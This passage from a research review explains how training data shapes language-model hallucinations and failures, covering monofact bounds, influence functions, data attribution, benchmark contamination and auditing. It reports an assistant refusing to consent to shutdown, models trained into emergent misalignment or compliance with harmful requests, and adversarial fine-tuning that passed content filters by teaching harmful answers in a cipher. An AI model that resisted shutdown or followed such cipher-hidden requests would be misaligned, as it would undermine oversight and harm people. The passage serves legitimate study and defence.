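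As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. At a monofact rate of 100%, the bound is nearly 100% minus miscalibration, so miscalibration must account for the gap of about 50 percentage points, and it did rise with the monofact rate. The size of the effect is specific to these models. A bigram model considers only the previous item, so it can easily attach one film's director to another film's year. Models that took more items into account hallucinated less.

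Miao and Kearns then made models overconfident on purpose. Adding one extra count for each of 312 statements, about 6% of the training data, halved hallucination in some bigram models. They also fine-tuned T5-Small, an older language model, on invented biographies with a monofact rate of 27.65%. In the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by about 40%. Calibration worsened and did not recover. The model's answers to direct questions also stopped improving, while answers in the run without repetition continued to improve.

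The 40% figure does not apply to the study's two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models. In these two, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages made no difference in any of the models. The measure also favours the method, because it counts false statements among those a model generates freely. A model that often generates statements about the 500 people whose facts were repeated will make fewer mistakes without having learned anything about the others. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that repeated facts may be overrepresented in a model's output.

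Other forms of miscalibration make hallucination worse. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. A smaller ε means stricter privacy and more noise. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles created after its pre-training data ended, and had it write articles on the same topics. A second model then checked the share of GPT-J's claims that the real articles supported.

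| Supported claims (%) | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, ε = 16 | Private, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science topics | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

The differences are small, and the one between 37.7% and 33.8% could be due to chance, but human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Noise flattens a model's probabilities, which makes wrong alternatives more likely, whereas the repetition in Miao and Kearns's experiments concentrated probability on statements the model had learned well. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate set by the bound, but the actual rate depends on which statements the model makes more probable.

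Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data, and under the strictest settings even the highest frequencies they tried were not enough. Ordinary training needs less repetition, but Wei and colleagues' Hubble models also memorised a text less well when it made up a smaller share of the corpus. The Kalai–Vempala theory leaves out this failure to retain rare text, since it would predict hallucination even for a model that retained every sentence.

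### Missing facts and scientific discovery

New discoveries are also absent from the training data. If every unseen statement were equally likely to be true, a model could make a discovery only by extraordinary luck. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore change this assumption by defining a frontier of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If a share γ of the statements the model generates on this frontier is true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination when γ is 50%, and one per nine hallucinations when γ is 10%. Under their assumptions, the monofact rate helps set both a lower and an upper bound on discoveries.

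They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B on datasets with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. In one task, the models had to name a material with given properties, and the test used materials added to a public database after the training data's cutoff date. In the other, they had to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified activity. Higher monofact rates led to more discoveries in both tasks and both models. gpt-oss-20b also hallucinated more as the monofact rate rose when tested on unseen materials from the same period as the training data. After three or five passes through the materials data instead of one, calibration worsened as the monofact rate rose, and the gain in discoveries disappeared.

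Uzunoglu and colleagues use "monofact" loosely, though. In the materials task, it means a set of chemical elements that occurs once, so water and hydrogen peroxide count as the same item because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen. A dataset with a monofact rate of zero can therefore still mention each material only once. The experiment shows that examples from unfamiliar combinations of elements help more than further examples from familiar ones. Variety alone doesn't explain this, since the trend persisted when the researchers kept the number of combinations fixed, at least for monofact rates up to 40%.

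### False statements in the corpus

These bounds don't cover false training data. Kalai and Vempala assume that the corpus contains only facts. In Das and Srivastava's version, a fact is whatever can occur in the source of the data, so a popular myth would count as a fact. The monofact rate can't be used to detect such a myth either, because a myth repeated on a thousand pages is not a monofact.

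The effect of a false statement in the training data depends on how many correct statements contradict it and on how the program picks tokens. Suppose ten pages give a person's birthday, and one of them is wrong. The loss weights all ten equally, so a model that matches its data gives the wrong date about 10% of the time when the program samples, and never when the program always picks the most probable date. If seven of the ten pages had copied the wrong date from each other, those rates would be 70% and 100%. The effect of flipped labels in fine-tuning likewise depends on whether they are the majority.

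Models reproduce errors from their training data. Kalai and colleagues cite research on common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues, which found medical language models vulnerable to data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training text. Controlled poisoning experiments can show that false text changes a model, but they don't show how many of an ordinary model's hallucinations come from ordinary mistakes on the web. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives an error rate of 2–3% for training data. That average is a poor guide to the error rate on a particular subject, since errors are likely to cluster around myths and outdated facts.

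Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces this kind of hallucination for common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can correct well-known myths this way, but they can't supply every birthday missing from the corpus.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Correct training data can also cause false answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if all the model's answers were wrong, including 16 sampled answers for each set. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data while keeping the size of the dataset fixed.

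The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything, they had done clear harm. The researchers summarised accuracy on new test questions as

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

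where |*D*| is the size of the dataset and each *N* is the number of examples of that type the model has learned so far. If half of the dataset is unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has learned the rest. The damage was greatest after training on unknown facts alone. Accuracy on questions that the original model had answered most reliably was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

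In a follow-up, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe this as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave these results:

| Parameters that training could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts outside the training set |
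|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning itself did little harm, as the last row shows. A developer who only wants to teach a format can train the attention layers, which learned the format but hardly any facts. For a developer who does want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation. They first train the model briefly on known facts and freeze a copy. Further training then minimises

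$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

where the second term penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the frozen copy. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

They also tested why the forgetting happens, and found that it depended on the names in the new facts. After learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, there was almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly disturb old ones with similar internal representations. If the model had forgotten because it ran out of room for facts, or because training on answers it didn't know taught it to guess, any unknown fact should have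 done damage, whatever the name. The result doesn't rule out that such training also makes a model more likely to guess, because the test used only questions that the model could already answer.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the names in the new answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The harm is smaller in ordinary fine-tuning, which contains fewer new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, its accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started.

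### Tests that reward guessing

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that it rarely does so because of how developers score models. When a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero, guessing can only raise the score. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. If it leaves the rest blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about ten more right and scores about 70, but it also gives about 30 false answers.

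They examined ten widely used evaluations. Nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives at most partial credit. The same incentive to guess exists in reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's mathematics grader, for instance, scores an honest "I don't know" no higher than a false answer.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

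$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, so the guesser in the example falls to 40 and the cautious model keeps its 60. At 0.9 a mistake costs nine points.

The theory about missing facts explains why a base model produces false birthdays, and the scoring explains why later training doesn't stop it. The arithmetic of the incentive is sound, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much a different scoring rule would reduce hallucination.

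They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator that otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Mohsin and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. Their main proof lists all models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. But the proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how many false answers a model has to give. It also doesn't show how often models fail on questions people ask.

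### Wrong answers despite the relevant knowledge

Models sometimes make errors even though they can produce the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions to test this. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules one out. With only the two names to choose from, models from four companies had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%.

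The researchers also asked about the two decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason only briefly, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, which account for 61% of its errors. Knowledge did matter, since the error rate was 40% where the model had missed at least one of the facts.

The researchers attribute these errors to frequent associations in the training data, which override the details of a question. Texts link special relativity with Einstein so often that a model may choose him even when the description specifies a physicist who did not formulate the theory. Errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the better known, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.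 The researchers suggest that the strength of particular associations matters more than fame. They did not measure how often any of these associations occur in the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

A second test used 500 questions about everyday choices, each containing the information needed to answer it. In one example of the problem, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates in the test ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. Adding facts to the corpus is unlikely to fix these mistakes.

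### What the monofact rate predicts for released models

The experiments on monofacts used small models or fine-tuning datasets whose composition the researchers controlled. None measured the monofact rate of a released model's pre-training corpus and compared it with that model's errors. A monofact rate of 20% therefore can't yet be used to predict that 20% of a model's answers will be false.

Measuring the rate would be difficult. A program that fails to recognise the same fact in different words will count common facts as monofacts. Copied pages, which are common on the web, cause the opposite error, because the Good–Turing estimate assumes independent observations. If a developer duplicated every page in a corpus, no fact would appear exactly once and the rate would drop to zero, although the corpus would still lack the same facts.

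The bound also assumes that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely than another, but real facts have patterns. A model that has never seen a person's native language stated can often infer it from their place of birth, and will hallucinate less than the bound suggests. Post-training weakens the assumption of calibration, and a released model may search the web or decline to answer. The theory also weights each fact by how often people write about it, which may not match how often users ask about it. Someone who asks only about famous people will get far fewer false birthdays than someone who asks about names from local obituaries.

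Comparisons between languages offer a rough check on released models. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports lower hallucination rates in English and German than in Danish and Icelandic, which is expected if models have seen fewer facts in the smaller languages. An automatic classifier marked between 7% and 17% of the tokens in five models' Danish answers as hallucinated. But the classifier may raise more false alarms in smaller languages, and it has more chances to do so because models split the same content into more tokens. A model with a weaker command of Icelandic could also get facts wrong that it gives correctly in English.

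## Tracing one failure to its training examples

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a web corpus of 160 billion tokens. The model completed the sentence "Présent is in the following language:" with "English" instead of "French". The researchers searched all 365 million passages in the corpus for those that had pushed the model towards the wrong answer. One of the top results repeats the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over.

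Blaming that page means claiming that the model would have been less likely to answer "English" if the developers had retrained it in the same way without the page. Attribution is meant to estimate this counterfactual. Finding the answer on a page isn't enough to show that the page made a difference, and pages that don't contain the answer can also affect what the model says. Researchers first narrow down the passages with methods that need less computation than retraining. The counterfactual is more complicated in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* notes that when a learner shapes its own later data, leaving out an early example also changes what it learns from afterwards.

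### Text search with OLMoTrace

The approach that needs the least computation is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for OLMo 2 and related models, whose training data contains about 3.2 billion documents. The tool uses a sorted index, which makes phrases quick to count, to find the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens, giving priority to long ones made of rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher for sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

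If a model says when the Space Needle was built, a user can open the matching training pages and judge how reliable they are. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer, since the model might have written the same sentence without that page. A one-word answer such as "English" matches far too many pages for a user to single one out.

The search can also miss a source that has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. This metric averages a score for each snippet, which is 1 when the true source is ranked first, 1/2 when it is ranked second, and so on.

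### Gradient similarity

A text's gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on that text would change if the parameter increased. Training on a passage *z* moves the parameters a small step η against its gradient. This changes the loss on a question and its answer, *q*, by about

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, −1) for *q* and (1, −3) for *z*. Their dot product is 2 + 3 = 5, so a step of 0.01 on *z* lowers the loss on the answer by about 0.05. The passages with the highest dot products are the ones suspected of causing the failure.

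Long or unusual passages have large gradients and can rank first for every question. Dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts, reduces the problem. When Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those stating a given fact, this change alone raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266. Noise is still a problem because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, one example's effect is spread thinly over a vast number of parameters. Storage is also a problem, since the index for the web corpus took up 87 terabytes even with each gradient compressed to about 65,000 numbers.

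Comparing activations is faster than comparing gradients. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the projection difference used with persona vectors is a simplified form of the influence calculation described below. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

### Influence functions

Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one extra training step. An influence function also allows for the rest of the data, which holds the parameters in place. If *f* measures some output, such as the log probability of the wrong answer, then removing *z* from *N* examples changes it by about

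$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a shift in the parameters. The shift is small where the loss curves steeply, because moving further would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient of *f* converts this shift into a change in the output.

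A model with one parameter is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a program predicts delivery prices at £θ per kilogram and learns from ten parcels of 2 kg each. Each cost £4, but a clerk entered one as £24. With the loss ½(2θ − *y*)², where *y* is the recorded price, the best fit is θ = 3. The program therefore quotes £15 for a 5 kg parcel that should cost £10.

At θ = 3 the wrong entry has a gradient of (6 − 24) × 2 = −36. The Hessian is 2² = 4, and the quote for 5 kg changes by 5 for each unit of θ. The estimated effect of removing the entry is

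$$\frac{1}{10}\times 5\times\frac{1}{4}\times(-36) = -4.5$$

which would lower the quote to £10.50. Actual retraining gives £10. The estimate is slightly off because it ignores the curvature that the removed parcel itself contributed. Removing one of the correct entries would raise the quote by about 50p, so the formula picks out the right culprit.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximated it layer by layer with EK-FAC, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel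 in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay.

These results are estimates from a search of only part of the corpus, and the researchers did not retrain the models without the passages. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but large models are not trained that far. Grosse and colleagues explain that it therefore approximates a more local effect, which is how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it on one example while keeping its other outputs close to what they were. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in parameters need not change behaviour.

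### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar, their own method, which combines normalised gradients with a rough approximation of the Hessian. They tested both on 5,415 facts. BM25's ten top-ranked passages included one that states the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar's. They then took one extra training step on each passage, which raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

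The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most influence the model to state it. Many influential passages seem only to make an answer more likely in general, for instance by mentioning a common country or linking a name with a nationality. However, this test starts from the finished model, which may have learned the fact from the supporting passages much earlier, in which case another training step on them would add little. The test also favours TrackStar, whose score is close to an estimate of the effect of such a step.

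The model answered 1,592 questions incorrectly. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer, but many of those answers were also correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the answer key listed Australia, and both countries have a park with that name. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. False pages could have caused only a minority of the errors, although TrackStar may have missed some of these pages.

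Later work found that the usual gradient methods miss more of the responsible documents when many documents teach the same fact in different words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, the method from *TRAK* (2023) found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, the *TRAK* method found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%.

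They trace much of the failure to the loss. A token's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Once the model predicts the decisive token with a probability of 0.99, that token adds little to the document's gradient, and the other tokens outweigh it. Removing this factor and scoring each document by its ten strongest tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

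Yu and colleagues also confirmed the improvement by retraining, on a benchmark in which a model learns facts from Wikipedia abstracts. When they removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the corrected one, averaged over eight retraining runs.

### Variation between training runs

Influence estimates can change even if the data stays the same. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (*f-INE*, 2025) swapped the order of two images in the training data of a small network that reads handwritten digits. One image's influence score was high when it came first and much lower when it came second.

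Averaging over many runs helps, but it can hide differences that matter to a developer. Suppose that removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but a developer who retrains once will probably benefit only from removing the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish runs with the example from runs without it. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) likewise try to predict the whole distribution of outputs over training runs.

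Influence scores may be more stable for fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different runs of the same model. Scores from different models agreed much less, and on two of three datasets some of the correlations were negative. A list of suspect examples for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

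### Retraining without the suspects

Retraining, with random removal as the control, tests an estimate directly. Most such tests concern fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new answers and the old refusals. They then looked for preference pairs in which the activations for the preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

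Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels of top-ranked pairs reduced them by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out responses from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. Both alternatives worked better than the ranking when the researchers removed only a few pairs. The ranking also showed what was wrong with the data. Matlin and colleagues consider this the distinctive use of attribution, because the most influential past examples are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

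Paulo and colleagues traced emergent misalignment in Olmo 3 to individual examples of bad career advice. After training on all 5,900 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% made little difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. These differences are modest but credible because each condition was repeated over twelve training runs. The influence ranking was informative, but no small group of examples was responsible for the misalignment, since training on a random 5% produced roughly the same rate as training on all of them. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but this explained only part of the ranking.

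A single answer can be a poor starting point for tracing a trait to its training examples. Kowal and colleagues traced an answer that recommended violent revenge and happened to mention identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms and tax relief. When the researchers targeted a persona vector for "evil" instead, the method identified examples about conspiracies, crime and oppression. They confirmed the persona vector's advantage by filtering four fine-tuning datasets and retraining.

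For false statements, the evidence from retraining comes from planted errors. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes fine-tuning data altered to give Canada as the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each altered name and retraining reduced the false answers, and attribution methods did better than simpler baselines. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions an unplanted case, in which Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. *HART* (Liang, 2026) tests a method for tracing hallucinations against annotated evidence, and the method beat BM25. This test measures agreement with the annotations, but only retraining could show whether the model would have answered differently without the evidence.

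### Why removal can fail

Removal may fail because near-copies remain. If the clerk had made the same mistake on two of the ten parcels, the fitted price would be £4 per kilogram, and removing one wrong entry would still leave it at £3.11. If a language model always gives its most probable answer, and ten pages give the same wrong date while only one gives the right date, deleting any one of the ten probably won't change the answer. Each page then has no effect by the counterfactual definition, although together they caused the error. Current methods find only some of the copies. EK-FAC found 45% in the test with 50 documents per fact, so removing the 50 documents it ranked highest would leave more than half of those the model learned the fact from.

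Some habits persist whichever examples researchers remove from the data they search. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a mid-trained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven of its habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. Except for refusals, this generally reduced the habits no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the phrase less common in the model's answers. Even deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

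The same methods had worked on a simpler problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and had each method choose 6,000 to remove:

| Chosen by | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
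| Probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge did best because a reader can recognise risky financial advice. EK-FAC removed more of this advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. This may be because some examples contribute more to misalignment than others, or because results vary between runs.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven habits in mid-training, which included similar assistant-style data, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, but not refusals. Adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems brought refusals back, so the evidence for those examples comes from adding them as well as removing them. When they started from a model that had not been through mid-training,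 filtering worked somewhat better, as expected if their explanation is right.

The experiment used only 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the starting model gave usable answers 14.5% of the time, so some of the apparent new habits may reflect the model learning to give usable answers at all. If the explanation is right, the examples responsible are in the mid-training data, so searching the fine-tuning data cannot find them.

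## Dataset analysis compared with behavioural tests

Dataset analysis measures properties of the training data, while behavioural tests evaluate a model's outputs on chosen prompts. Neither is enough on its own to link a flaw in the data to a model failure. Someone searching the corpus might find the law revision page with its leaked questions and two wrong answers, but that wouldn't show that the page had changed any model. A tester might ask a model about filing deadlines abroad and get false ones, but couldn't tell from those answers whether the cause was that page, a thousand others like it or a lack of pages about other countries.

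| Defect and suspected failure | Dataset analysis | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: inflated scores | Finds copies of test questions and, with more work, paraphrases. Can't show how many points they added. | Recitation and altered questions can expose memorised answers. Usually misses paraphrases, and altered questions may just be harder. |
| Label noise: wrong predictions | Estimates the share of wrong labels, but confuses hard examples with wrong ones. | Measures errors on held-out questions. Misses errors that the answer key shares. |
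| Skewed coverage or associations: skewed outputs | Counts whom and what the text mentions. The count may not predict outputs after post-training. | Measures the skew in outputs, but the result changes with the prompt. |
| Hidden signals: unwanted traits | Keyword searches and readers find nothing in lists of numbers. Methods that use a model's activations or probabilities sometimes do. | Finds the trait if someone asks the right question under the right system prompt. |
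| Rare or missing facts: hallucination | Counts how often a fact occurs, if the program recognises it in other words. | Finds false answers, but not whether the fact was rare, missing or wrong in the data. |

Anyone with an account can run a behavioural test on a public model, but dataset analysis requires the data, or a search tool built by someone who has it. An n-gram search takes little enough compute to cover a whole corpus, while having a language model read everything takes at least one call per document. The compute needed for a behavioural test depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

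### A leak that the scores did not reveal

A publicly funded German consortium trained Soofi S, a base model for German and English, on about 27 trillion tokens and published much of the data. In July 2026, people reading one of the published datasets found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in English and in machine-translated German. Some were from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which the developers had reported scores.

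Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, confirmed the leak and explained how it happened. They had meant the dataset to contain paraphrases of the official training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train" by default. The team's program selected data by that label, so it selected the test questions. The same mistake brought in three other tests, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

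The developers had tracked benchmark scores during the late stage of training that used this dataset. The GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but it rose gradually, and other scores rose too, including an 18.3-point gain on HumanEval, the programming test. The final GPQA Diamond score was not suspiciously high either. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the best models had passed 95% by September 2026. A recitation test might not have detected the leaked questions either, since they were reworded.

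Reading the data confirmed the leak but did not measure its effect. Droste and colleagues describe the effect as slow inflation but report no matched run without the leaked questions, so nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise was genuine learning. They removed the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for all models and released a corrected dataset.

To address the cause, they also added an approved list to their pipeline, specifying which part of each benchmark is for training. They now screen their final training mixtures for n-gram overlap with their tests as well, but this would probably miss most paraphrases, as the usual filters did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

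### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a failure occurs on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent random prompts all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing a failure that occurs on 1 prompt in 10,000.

| Failure occurs on | Missed by 1,000 prompts | Missed by 10,000 | Missed by 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
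| 1 prompt in 1,000 | 37% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | <0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Testers need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 failure at least once. They then have to recognise it. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, those 30,000 prompts produce about 300 false flags and three real ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which an auditor model held conversations based on about 750 starting instructions, for a total of around 100,000 queries. Anthropic says the audit is bound to miss some very rare failures because real use is so much larger. The queries also aren't independent, since many of them explore the same scenario. If a failure depends on a situation that occurs in only 1 in 10,000 scenarios, an audit of 750 randomly chosen scenarios has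 a 93% chance of missing it, however many queries the auditor makes in each. Averages can also hide failures, because a severe failure in a few conversations may produce the same score as a mild one in all of them.

A program that searches the training data can check every item, so it misses what it is looking for only when it fails to recognise it. A person or model that reads a random sample can also miss rare items by chance, as a behavioural tester can. If 1% of the examples in a fine-tuning set are harmful, someone who reads 20 at random has an 82% chance of seeing none.

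### Auditors with the data, the model or both

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, compared dataset analysis with behavioural tests on the same models. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers made eight harmful versions of GPT models, using datasets that passed the usual content filters, and five harmless versions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 audited each version 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

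| What the auditor could use | Harmful versions detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0% |
| A benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Data, questions and benchmark | 35.6% | 1.9% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark the auditor can adapt | 47.7% | 45.3% |
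| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and a Python tool | 56.2% | 6.2% |

The data was the most useful single source, and far more useful once the auditor could use it to design tests. One dataset taught the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Ordinary questions did not reveal the problem, because the model misbehaved only in the cipher. The auditor read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to send a harmful request. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one complied.

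The 56.2% figure is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless versions, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools detected 6.2%. Its AUC over all possible cut-offs was 0.811, lower than the 0.849 for the data alone.

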